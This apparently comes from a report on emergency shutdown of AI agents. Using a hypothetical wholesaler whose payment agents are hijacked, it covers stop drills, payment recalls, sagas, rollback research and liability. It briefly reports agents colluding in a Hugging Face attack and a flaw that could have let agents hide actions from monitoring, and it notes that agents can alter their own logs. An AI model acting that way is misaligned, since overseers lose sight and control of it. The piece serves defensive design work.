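The train had been stationary for hours but was not in a safe state, because it could not be left unsupervised. It stayed still only while a machine was running, and someone else had good reason to turn that machine off. The Canadian authorities responded with rules on securing a train after it stops. They required railways to protect unattended locomotives on main track from unauthorised entry, and banned leaving a locomotive unattended there while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

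The wholesaler could make a comparable mistake. Suppose its IT staff block the payment helper with a filter on the helper's own server and go home. That night, another employee restarts the server to install an update. The helper starts again automatically, but the filter does not, and the payments resume. If the gateway had permanently revoked the helper's credential, the payments would have stayed blocked after the restart. Before leaving a halted agent unattended, staff should check whether the stop would stay in force after a restart, a power failure or the end of somebody's shift.

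They should also check what the stop has left unfinished. A half-updated supplier record, with a new name but an old account number, could mislead the next person who uses it. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent diverts power from desalination plants, and the plants stay out of action for days after the agent is halted. The agent does no further harm, but people have no drinking water, so that system is not in a safe state either.

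The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but it does not define the term. Perez found no law that specifies the order in which to stop the parts of an agentic system. Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to work out its safe state in advance.

### Stand-down drills

An organisation can test its stop before an emergency. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have ceased all activity and can no longer reach its systems. It also proposes giving agents no access to systems until the organisation is sure they will stop when ordered.

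The proposal rightly includes testing agents together. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Testing one agent at a time could have missed this.

The drill should show that the tools reject an agent's requests even when it keeps sending them, rather than test whether the agent obeys. An agent that stops when asked may not do so in an emergency, especially if an intruder controls it. The wholesaler could run copies of its agents on a test version of the gateway, order a stop in the middle of a batch, and have a test program keep submitting payments with the old credentials.

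The drill has to last longer than the longest-lived token and run past the next scheduled job. A ten-minute drill may miss a job due at the end of the hour. Staff should also record what legitimate work stopped, since a drill may be the first time anyone notices that customer refunds depend on the payment helper.

Drills cannot make anyone sure that a stop will work. If the drills are independent and resemble real emergencies, 20 successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 14%. Showing that it is no higher than 1% would take 299 successes in a row. Varying the conditions is more useful, for example by taking the token issuer offline, filling the scheduler or restarting a server after the stop. The wholesaler could let the agents draft payments at first, let them send small ones after several varied drills, and repeat the drills whenever it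 adds a tool or another helper.

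## What happens to transactions the agents have begun or completed

Even if the stop works perfectly, the wholesaler still has to account for 60 payments. Each is an affected transaction, meaning an action with outside effects that the stop interrupts, delays or calls into question. As Gulf News points out, a business that has halted its agent must still check whether a payment is pending, has been completed or can be stopped.

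Staff can sort the payments into five classes and decide what to do with each:

| Class | Meaning | If misdirected | If legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued | No outside company has accepted the payment | Cancel it | Check the account, then release it |
| In transit | A gateway or bank has accepted it, but the money has not arrived | Ask the bank to cancel it at once | Let it arrive |
| Completed and reversible | The money has arrived, and the recipient can still return it | Ask for it back | Mark the invoice as paid |
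| Completed and irreversible | Nothing the wholesaler does will bring the money back | Record the loss and limit the consequences | Mark the invoice as paid |
| Unknown | Nobody can tell yet whether the payment went out | Find out first | Find out first |

Suppose the wholesaler later discovers that an intruder had changed some suppliers' account numbers, and that 12 of the day's 60 payments were misdirected:

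| | Queued | In transit | Settled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected | 3 (€12,000) | 5 (€20,000) | 4 (€16,000) | 12 (€48,000) |
| Legitimate | 12 (€48,000) | 20 (€80,000) | 16 (€64,000) | 48 (€192,000) |

The stop itself saves only the €12,000 in the three queued payments, which are the easiest to fix and can wait. The five payments in transit are still moving toward the intruder's account, and the intruder may be withdrawing the money from the four that have settled. Staff should therefore call the bank before cleaning up the queue.

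Halting the payment helper also holds up €48,000 owed to 12 honest suppliers, and at 14:00 nobody knows which payments are legitimate. The finance manager could phone those suppliers to confirm their accounts, using phone numbers from old contracts instead of the suspect database, and pay them by hand. Someone must then remove the 12 jobs from the scheduler, or the helper will pay the suppliers again when it restarts.

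### When a payment order can still be cancelled

In the United States, a bank has to cancel a customer's payment only if it has not yet accepted the order. Section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states enact individually, lets the customer cancel if the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act on the cancellation before it accepts the order. A bank that passes money on for a customer generally accepts an order by carrying it out.

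The Minnesota Statutes' *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* lets the customer cancel by telephone. But if the customer and the bank have agreed on a security procedure, the bank must verify the call that way unless it agrees to the cancellation anyway. The wholesaler's clerk may notice the fraud in time but be unable to stop a payment because only the finance manager knows the code. Once the bank has accepted the payment order, a cancellation works only if the bank agrees or the payment system's rules allow it, according to BankersOnline's *Reversing a Domestic Wire Transfer* (2006).

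The EU's cut-off usually comes earlier. Under article 80 of the second Payment Services Directive, a customer generally cannot revoke an order once its own bank has received it, unless the bank agrees. The wholesaler would have no right to cancel any of the 25 payments in transit, whereas under the American rule it could still cancel those its bank had received but not carried out.

The directive gives customers longer to revoke payments dated for a later day, until the end of the business day before that date. If the payment helper submitted every payment one business day before its due date, all 45 payments it had sent by 14:00 could still be revoked, and suppliers would get their money on the usual date. Instant transfers, by contrast, arrive within seconds, so a stop can prevent little beyond the payments still in the queue.

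At 14:00 the wholesaler has to decide whether to ask the bank to recall all 25 payments, most of which are probably honest. With a 30% chance of fraud, and one payment in five misdirected if there is fraud, each payment has a 6% chance of being misdirected. If half of all recalls succeed, recalling a €4,000 payment saves €120 on average, which is worthwhile if recalling an honest payment costs less than about €128 in fees and apologies.

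Recalls are more likely to catch fraud if the payments are chosen more carefully. If eight of the 25 payments are going to recently changed accounts, and any fraud is among those eight, the chance that each is fraudulent rises to about 19%. Recalling those eight is then worthwhile even if each mistaken recall costs €460.

Suppose the bank stops three of the five misdirected payments in transit and recovers one of the four that settled. Counting the three in the queue, the wholesaler has saved €28,000 and lost €20,000. Liability rules determine who bears that loss.

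### Sagas and the point of no return

A payment is usually one step in a longer process, and stopping an agent can leave that process half done. Database researchers faced a similar problem in the 1980s with transactions that ran for hours or days. Locking the data until such a transaction finished held up everyone else who needed it.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting the long transaction into steps, T1 to Tn, each of which is a complete transaction by itself. Each step has a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on, that offsets its effect. The system then guarantees that either every step runs or, if the process fails after step j, the following sequence does:

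T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

At the wholesaler, paying an invoice might take four steps:

1. Enter the invoice. To compensate, void the entry.
2. Set aside €4,000 from the purchasing budget. To compensate, release it.
3. Send the payment.
4. Mark the invoice as paid.

If the gateway rejects the payment at step 3, the system releases the €4,000 and then voids the invoice. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

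Releasing the money means adding €4,000 to the current budget, because restoring the old figure would erase the record of anything other staff had spent in the meantime. Garcia-Molina and Salem make the same point about airline bookings. Cancelling a seat should subtract one from the current number of reservations, because other people may have booked or cancelled since the seat was reserved.

*Saga Pattern*, a guide for software designers from arc42, defines the pivot as the step after which a process must go forward. The steps before it need compensating transactions, and the steps after it must be retryable until they succeed. Here the pivot is the payment. If an emergency stop falls between steps 3 and 4, the supplier has the money but the invoice is still open, and the next payment run may pay it again. Somebody has to finish step 4, and it should not be the agent under suspicion.

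Sagas handle interrupted work better than fraud. When a payment goes to an intruder, all four steps succeed, so no failure triggers a compensating transaction, and a person has to notice the fraud and order one. Other processes can also read a saga's unfinished results and act on them. If the record-editing helper has saved a false account number, restoring the old number corrects the record but doesn't reverse payments that used the false one. Finding those payments requires logs that link each payment to the record it used.

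An emergency stop can also block the actions needed to undo a transaction. If the wholesaler revokes the helper's only payment credential, nobody can use it to request a refund. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents under controlled permissions, treats any compensating action as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. The wholesaler could keep a second credential, out of the agents' reach, that can cancel orders and request refunds but cannot send payments.

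Compensating transactions can also fail, for example because of a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing an alternative version in advance or having a programmer repair the faulty one. They admit that manual repair is inelegant, but it is practical, and everyone else can keep working because a saga holds no locks while it waits.

### Retries and unknown outcomes

The stop may cut the connection while the helper is sending the first of the 15 queued payments. If the gateway's reply never arrives, the payment stays marked as queued in the wholesaler's records, even if the gateway accepted it. Sending it again could pay the supplier twice.

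The usual protection against duplicate payments is a unique request number. The gateway stores the number with the result, and if the same number arrives again, it returns the stored result without making another payment. *Agent libOS* describes an earlier research system, RIFL, that prevents duplicates this way, using stable request identities and lasting records of completed requests.

After an emergency stop, however, staff should find out what happened by asking the gateway for the status of that request number, rather than by sending even a protected retry. If the first request never reached the gateway, the retry will make the payment, possibly to the intruder.

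*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) treats an outcome as unknown until the tool offers a way to resolve it, such as a status check or a lasting acknowledgement. It also counts compensating too early as an error, even if the result turns out to be right. For example, if the wholesaler demands a refund of a €4,000 payment that never went out, the supplier might send back money it never received.

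Restoring an agent from a backup can also cause duplicates. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that rolling back an agent's context (the information it is working from) is always possible, but rolling back its effects on the world is only sometimes possible. If staff restored the payment helper to its state at noon, it would have no record of the 45 payments it had sent since then. The helper should therefore take each request number from the invoice, so that a second attempt carries the same number as the first.

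A request number prevents duplicates only at the service that checks it. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) notes that methods for staging actions and handling duplicates do not guarantee that an action happens exactly once across different systems. If the finance manager pays an invoice through the bank's website, the gateway has no record of that payment and will accept the helper's payment too.

### Why compensation is not erasure

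A refund restores the wholesaler's balance but doesn't undo the payment's other effects. The supplier may already have shipped goods, and both companies' accounts still show the original transfer.

Emails are harder to compensate for than payments. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem, and a mistaken cheque with a stop-payment message to the bank. They give firing a missile as an example of an action that may be impossible to undo. A second email works well if the recipient reads it before acting on the first. But if the purchasing agent emails a supplier to order €30,000 of custom packaging and the supplier starts cutting cardboard, the wholesaler can cancel the order but can't reverse the cutting. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* calls this a phantom compensation, because the system has offset the original action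 but an outside consequence remains.

Disclosing data is harder to reverse. If an agent emails the supplier list to an intruder, the wholesaler can ask the intruder to delete it, but it can't check for copies. It can only make the data less useful, by changing any passwords in the file and warning suppliers to expect forged invoices. Bank account numbers can be changed with some effort, but prices and trading history can't, and a competitor that has seen them will remember them.

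Actions that cannot be undone or compensated for, such as deleting a company's only records, need approval beforehand. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes labelling each action in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. That seems right, although the label can depend on the action's contents as much as on the tool used. An email asking a supplier for its opening hours needs no compensation, but if the supplier list is attached, the disclosure cannot be undone.

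### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after its trading system ran out of control, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

Before trading opened on 1 August 2012, Knight installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched that function on. Because of a change made in 2005, the function no longer stopped once it had filled a customer's order.

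The server therefore kept sending orders. In response to 212 small customer orders, it made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the technology team looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began running the old function too, which made the problem worse.

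Removing new software is a sort of compensating action, and it helps only if the new software is at fault, whereas Knight could have disconnected the system without diagnosing the problem. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, which makes this a very clear case for stopping first. The SEC concluded that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

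A broker can offset an unwanted purchase by selling the shares, but only at the current market price. Knight's orders had distorted those prices. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors had traded at the distorted prices, gaining or losing money as a result, and Knight's later sales could not undo those trades.

Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, at any or all of the trading venues they are connected to. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

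A cancel command alone would have done little for Knight, because it cannot undo completed trades and the faulty server would have replaced the cancelled orders with new ones. Blocking new orders has to come before cancelling existing ones, as it does with an agent's tasks. The duty to identify who is responsible for each order might have helped more, because Knight's staff could not quickly work out where the unwanted positions were coming from.

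The trading rule does not apply to the wholesaler's payments, but the wholesaler could ask for something similar in its contract with the gateway. A single command would cancel all of one agent's orders that the gateway can still cancel and list the rest.

### Research on undoing what agents do

Computer scientists have been trying to build this kind of recovery into the software that runs agents. In 2024 Shishir Patil and colleagues proposed GoEX, a system that would let people check an agent's actions afterwards and undo them, or at least limit the damage. In 2025 Edward Chang and Longling Geng published SagaLLM, which applied sagas to groups of agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM works out the compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. A later system, STRATUS, has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of the actions taken.

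Rollback features are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It found none that measured how well a system could undo a tool's effects after the agent's authority had lapsed. An emergency stop that revokes credentials creates that situation, so existing experiments give only indirect evidence of how well recovery would work.

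*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) criticised SagaLLM for relying on a language model to plan the recovery. RAC instead logs every use of a tool, then works backwards through the log, looking up the opposite of each action, such as cancelling a flight that was booked. In the paper's hardest test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and two ordinary agents in none. With GPT-5.4, a more capable model, all four systems failed all three runs.

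Three runs are too few to rank the systems. Perera and most of his colleagues also work for WSO2, a software company. They had to modify SagaLLM because its published code did not run properly. Still, the failures with the stronger model suggest that better models won't automatically solve the problem.

Too much compensation is also a danger. In a scheduling test with no limit on its attempts, SagaLLM kept revising its plan and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. At the wholesaler, a similar fault could send refund demands to every honest supplier.

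If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it also treats the tool as having no side effects. Sending an email, for example, has no compensating action, so RAC could treat it as harmless even though it is irreversible. An emergency stop would be safer if it treated any action without a known remedy as irreversible until someone has checked.

Another approach is to delay irreversible actions. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built a system that carries out reversible actions immediately but holds irreversible ones, such as sending an email, until the whole group of related actions is ready to become final. If the workflow fails before then, the system discards the email. *Cordon* (2026) similarly separates local changes, which a system can roll back, from outside effects, which it must delay, audit or compensate for.

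Mohammadi and colleagues tested several methods on 500 emails that should not have gone out because the workflow behind them had failed:

| Method | Emails that went out wrongly |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga-style compensation | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix's gate | 0 |
| Atomix's gate, with the emails wrongly labelled | 300 |

All the methods delivered 500 valid emails in a parallel test, so the gate was not simply blocking everything. Two older methods also let no wrong emails out but needed more custom programming for each tool. The result for saga-style compensation was expected, since a saga cannot unsend an email. The last row is more useful for planning a stop because it shows that a gate protects only against actions that someone has correctly labelled as irreversible.

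A gate would suit the wholesaler's payments well. If it had held each payment for 30 minutes, then of the 45 payments the helper had sent by 14:00, the first 15 would have gone out and the last 30 would still have been held. If the misdirected payments were evenly spread among the 45, about €12,000 would have gone towards the intruder's account instead of €36,000.

Even with a gate, a workflow that ends in two irreversible actions may complete the first and fail on the second. Mohammadi and colleagues note that no system running above the tools can rule this out unless the tools can commit together, which ordinary email servers and many other services cannot do. When this happens, Atomix can only stop and report which action went through.

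A gate also releases anything that looks valid when the delay ends, including a payment to an intruder. It prevents fraud only if someone notices the problem in time, and a longer delay gives them more time to do so. Few invoices fall due within the hour, and the wholesaler could probably hold most payments overnight without any supplier minding.

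## Who pays for the losses

The wholesaler has lost €20,000 to the intruder, and its emergency shutdown has delayed payments to 12 honest suppliers. Four kinds of claimant may ask for compensation for losses caused by the agents or by the shutdown.

| Claimant | Example | Usual basis of the claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed by the agents before the stop | A supplier whose payment went to the intruder | Contract, negligence or product liability | Proving fault, or a kind of damage that the law covers |
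| Counterparties whose transactions are reversed | A packaging firm that has begun work on a cancelled order | Contract and agency law | Showing that the agent's order bound the wholesaler |
| Customers who lose a service | A shop whose refund is late because the payment helper is off | Contract | Terms that allow suspension |
| Companies halted by a mistaken order | An AI company that had to withdraw a safe model | A constitutional or statutory right to compensation | The doctrine of public necessity |

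### Harm before the stop

If a supplier's €4,000 went to the intruder, the wholesaler will usually have to pay again, because it agreed to pay for the goods and paying an impostor does not normally settle a debt.

Someone without a contract can sue for negligence, but must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a company cannot avoid liability by saying that nobody could have predicted its agent's actions. The harm only has to be of a foreseeable kind, and published incidents have made unauthorised, irreversible actions by agents foreseeable. Courts also weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. At 14:00 stopping cost €1,400 on average and waiting cost €7,200, so a wholesaler that knew about the strange account and did nothing for half an hour would have a weak defence. However, common-law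 courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to people without a contract.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in a case that may clarify what care an AI developer owes. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about safety. No court has ruled on these claims.

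Product liability does not require proof of carelessness. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective product, including software. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Earlier products stay under the old rules unless they are later substantially modified, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

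The directive helps victims by letting a court presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence or the product obviously malfunctioned. The manufacturer also cannot exclude its liability by contract, or reduce it because an intruder contributed to the damage. A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer too, so the wholesaler could be liable if it wrote its own agents.

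But only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property used exclusively for professional purposes does not count, nor does data used for professional purposes. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, that person may have a claim. The wholesaler cannot claim for its €20,000 loss, because it is a company and the loss is purely financial. It would have to rely on its contract with whoever supplied the agents, or on national negligence law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it.

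### Authority that outlasts revocation

Suppose the wholesaler revokes the purchasing agent's authority at 14:00 but forgets to disable the agent's mailbox. At 14:05 the agent emails a packaging firm to order €30,000 worth of custom boxes. The firm has filled twenty such orders from that address, and it cuts €6,000 worth of cardboard before the wholesaler phones to cancel.

If a human buyer had sent the email, the wholesaler would probably be bound by the order. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes that its principal, the person it acts for, wants it to act. It has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes it is authorised and the principal's conduct led to that belief. Under section 3.11, apparent authority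 can continue after actual authority ends, until the outsider's belief is no longer reasonable.

The rule is at least as old as *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879 in which a man's insanity ended his agent's actual authority, but the man remained bound to a trader who had not heard of the insanity. The principal created the appearance of authority and is usually better placed to correct it. Chest of Books' *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, an old treatise, would therefore have the principal notify everyone who has dealt with the agent and anyone else the earlier relationship is likely to mislead.

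The rule only partly fits software. The Restatement defines an agent as a person, and Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, says a computer program cannot be an agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a human agent who exceeds their authority is personally liable. The packaging firm, however, cannot recover €6,000 from a program.

Still, section 3.11 exists to protect the outsider, who is in the same position whether a person or a program sent the order. The Restatement's definition of apparent authority covers an "agent or other actor", which arguably leaves room for software. Courts could also use estoppel to reach a similar result. Estoppel makes a company liable if it carelessly leads someone to believe that an agency relationship exists and that person reasonably relies on the belief. Courts could also treat the program as the company's own means of communication.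 In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

The packaging firm's history with the wholesaler matters. According to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency*, apparent agency can never arise solely from the supposed agent's acts. If an intruder copied the purchasing agent and sent orders from an unfamiliar address to a firm that had never dealt with the wholesaler, the wholesaler would have a good argument that it was not bound by the orders.

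Notice is the hardest part to adapt, because an agent may deal with hundreds of companies faster than anyone can phone them. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that contracts treat a revocation as notice from the moment a shared registry records it. This favors the wholesaler over a supplier whose system has not yet received the revocation. A fairer rule would be that notice takes effect when the supplier's system receives the revocation, even if no employee reads it. Such a clause would not bind companies outside the contract, so a registry could give them notice only if legislation provided for it.

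### Customers who lose a service

If a contract allows a provider to suspend its service on reasonable suspicion of a security problem, the customer usually has no claim when it does. If the contract does not allow suspension, the provider may have to pay for breaching it, even though stopping was sensible. The terms should therefore specify how much evidence justifies a suspension, whether the provider must choose the most limited shutdown that would work, and whether the customer still pays for the days without service.

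The parties can also agree on a fixed sum for each day of interruption, which avoids a dispute about what the customer lost. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests such clauses, and suggests narrowing an agent's permissions when a full stop would be too expensive. It also proposes that a revocation take effect only after any agreed periods for notice and remedy have ended. That delay may be reasonable for an unpaid bill, but emergency stops need an exception, because one working day's notice would let the wholesaler's payment helper send another 480 payments.

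### When the state has to pay

In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Some courts make an exception for public necessity.

Police in McKinney, Texas, did about $50,000 of damage to Vicki Baker's home while pursuing an armed fugitive who had hidden there, and both her insurer and the city refused to pay (Gardner, 2025). A federal trial court ruled in her favour under the Takings Clause, but an appeals court reversed because of the necessity exception. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Justice Sotomayor wrote in *Baker v. City of McKinney* that Baker would undoubtedly have received compensation if the city had razed her home to build a park. She considered it a serious, unresolved question whether protecting the public from a fugitive should be treated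 differently.

The exception comes from cases about fire and war. In 1879 the Supreme Court held that Boston did not have to pay for a building that firefighters destroyed to stop a fire. In 1952 it ruled similarly on an oil terminal that the US military destroyed to keep it from the enemy. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2024), which supported Baker, would limit the exception to property that was about to be destroyed or seized anyway. Sotomayor made a similar distinction, calling the destruction of Baker's home "necessary, but not inevitable", as Reason reports. But in November 2025 another appeals court applied a necessity exception to a shop that police damaged in Los Angeles, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Carves Out Necessity Exception*.

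Suppose intruders control some AI agents, so officials order a payment gateway to refuse payments from all agents for a day. A company whose agents were not compromised loses a day's business that it would otherwise have kept. Under Sotomayor's distinction, it has a better claim than a company whose agents the intruders were already using. But it would first have to persuade a court that a one-day halt is a taking of its property, since the cases above involve physical damage.

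An honest mistake by officials may not help the company either. If courts ask only whether officials acted reasonably on the evidence they had, they can find an order necessary even if the danger did not exist. Cancelling the order does not restore what the company has already lost. Perez notes that after the 2010 drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

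The best argument for paying is that it is unfair for the government to make a few people bear costs that the whole public ought to share. Elrod and Oldham (2024) relied on this older principle when they dissented from the appeals court's refusal to rehear *Baker v. City of McKinney*. Paying would also give officials a reason to choose narrow orders. But officials who worry about the expense may act too late, and a company whose own carelessness caused the emergency does not deserve public money. A statute could deal with both problems by paying from the general budget and excluding companies at fault. Some emergency laws already provide for compensation, including Canada's Emergencies Act.

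### Should the law protect people who stop agents in good faith?

The argument for protecting the declarer, the person or company that orders a stop, has three premises:

1. Fear of liability makes declarers wait.
2. Waiting costs more than needless stops do.
3. Protection would bring stops forward without causing too many needless ones.

If all three are true, the law should protect declarers who act in good faith.

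There is little direct evidence for the first premise, but the incentives make it plausible. Suppose the payment gateway would owe the wholesaler €2,000 for a needless stop but would bear only 5% of a €24,000 fraud loss, or €1,200. The gateway would gain from stopping only if the probability of fraud were above 2,000 ÷ (1,200 + 2,000), or 62.5%, although stopping would reduce everyone's combined expected losses at any probability above 7.7%. The EU's product directive also requires courts to consider a manufacturer's own safety interventions when they decide whether a product was defective, so a manufacturer might worry that stopping its agent would look like an admission. The wholesaler's clerk probably worries more about losing the job than about a lawsuit.

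The second premise is true for the wholesaler at 14:00, but it can be false if the stop itself does damage or the evidence is very weak.

Complete immunity makes the third premise false, because a gateway that owed nothing for a needless stop would have a financial reason to halt payments on the slightest suspicion. Its incentives would be right if it bore the same share of both losses, which favours limited liability over none. If it paid 5% of the cost of a needless stop, or €100, it would break even at 100 ÷ 1,300, which is again 7.7%.

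Careless stops are another reason to limit the protection. A duty officer who halts every agent in a hospital after misreading an email may be acting honestly, so the law should also require reasonable cause, judged by what the officer could have learned in the time available. It should not excuse a company that failed to prepare a narrower stop, or that left its agents halted after learning that the alarm was false.

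Giving the declarer immunity also does nothing for the victims. If a needless stop delays a shop's refund and the shop misses its rent, the shop still bears the loss. It did not cause the stop and may not have benefited from it, so someone else should pay.

Insurance can pay the shop without ruining the declarer. The company whose money the stop was meant to protect should buy the insurance, since it gains most from early stops. At a 30% probability of fraud, covering the cost of needless stops would take €1,400 per alarm, plus the insurer's expenses. Before those expenses, the wholesaler would still be €5,800 better off than if it had waited. The insurer could then recover its payment from a declarer who had no reasonable cause. Baker's experience shows why the buyer should check whether the policy covers losses caused by the authorities.

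A compensation fund is more useful when the responsible company is insolvent or nobody is liable. The EU's Product Liability Directive allows member states to use compensation schemes in these cases, preferably without public money, but only for people harmed by defective products. A fund for losses from needless shutdowns would need its own law and perhaps a levy on companies that run agents. Companies that often shut down agents without reasonable cause should pay more into the fund, because otherwise it would reward carelessness.

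### The wholesaler's losses under two contracts

Suppose the wholesaler rents its agents from a vendor and the losses total €28,000. The intruder kept €20,000, the stop caused €2,000 in late fees and staff time, and the packaging firm cut €6,000 worth of cardboard. Assume the wholesaler owes the firm that €6,000 because the agent still had apparent authority.

Under contract A, the vendor may suspend the agents whenever it suspects a problem, owes nothing for doing so, and pays at most €1,000 for any incident. Under contract B, the vendor pays half of the losses before a stop and half of the cost of any good-faith stop, whoever orders it. The vendor also pays for anything the agents do after it has received a revocation, which in this case it had received by 14:05.

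| Loss | Wholesaler pays under A | Vendor pays under A | Wholesaler pays under B | Vendor pays under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money the intruder kept | €19,000 | €1,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Late fees and staff time | €2,000 | €0 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Cardboard | €6,000 | €0 | €0 | €6,000 |
| Total | €27,000 | €1,000 | €11,000 | €17,000 |

If the alarm had been false and the only loss were the €2,000, the wholesaler would pay all of it under contract A and half under contract B. The packaging firm signed neither contract, so it can claim its €6,000 from the wholesaler whichever contract applies. If the vendor went bankrupt, the wholesaler would still have to pay the firm.

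Contract B gives the vendor better incentives. The vendor bears half the loss from fraud and half the cost of a needless stop, so its break-even probability is 7.7%, the same as the wholesaler's. Under contract A, the vendor can save at most €1,000 by catching a fraud, so it has little reason to pay for good monitoring.

Contract B will also cost more. If a fraud like this happens on one working day in a thousand, or about once every four years, contract B shifts an average of €4,000 a year in losses from the wholesaler to the vendor, not counting needless stops. The vendor will probably add at least that much to its fees. The extra fee is worth paying if the wholesaler could not easily absorb a sudden loss of €27,000, or if the vendor can prevent such frauds more cheaply than the wholesaler can.

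## What must be recorded and when agents may restart

Under contract B, the vendor pays for the €6,000 worth of cardboard only if it had received the revocation before the purchasing agent emailed the packaging firm at 14:05. The wholesaler can prove this only if somebody wrote down when the vendor received it. That belongs in the declaration record, which the person ordering a stop opens with the order itself and which staff then add to. At 14:04 it might look like this:

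| Entry | Purpose | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Declarer | Identifies who can explain the stop | Duty officer, on the clerk's recommendation |
| Source of authority | Lets recipients check that the order is valid | Company policy: the duty officer may halt all payments |
| Time | Separates transactions before the stop from those after it | 14:00 |
| Evidence then available | Preserves what the declarer knew | Unknown account in one supplier's record; cause unknown; supplier not yet reached |
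| Scope | Defines what must stop | Purchasing agent, both helpers, and their tools, credentials and scheduled jobs |
| Expiry | Forces someone to renew or end the order | 18:00, unless the finance manager renews it |
| Commands sent | Lists what staff have tried to stop | 14:00, to the vendor, gateway, database and scheduler |
| Confirmations received | Lists what has acknowledged the stop | Gateway and scheduler 14:01, vendor 14:03, database none |
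| Affected transactions | Gives staff a list to work through | 15 payments queued, 25 in transit, 20 settled |
| Persons notified | Establishes who knew that the agents had lost their authority | Bank and finance manager, 14:04 |

The scope included the agents' tools, but nobody had sent a command to the mailbox. Anyone who compared the two entries at 14:04 could have seen this and closed the mailbox before the agent ordered the cardboard.

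The stop should not wait for the paperwork. A program can fill in the times, commands and confirmations, and the duty officer can add the rest within a few minutes. The evidence entry is the most urgent, because once the fraud is confirmed, people will remember being surer than they were. Reviewers will also use this entry later to judge the decision.

JetStream Security, which sells a kill switch for agents, claims that its product provides clear evidence of who stopped an agent and why, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*. Software can easily record who stopped an agent, but it can record the reason only if that person enters one.

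### Keeping the evidence trustworthy

An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did, so the log should be on a separate system that lets the agent add entries but not change or delete them. The gateway's and bank's records are even better, because neither the agent nor the wholesaler controls them.

A separate log doesn't help if some actions never reach it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Staff should therefore compare the log with the tools' records. If the gateway lists 45 payments and the log lists 43, they need to find out why two are missing.

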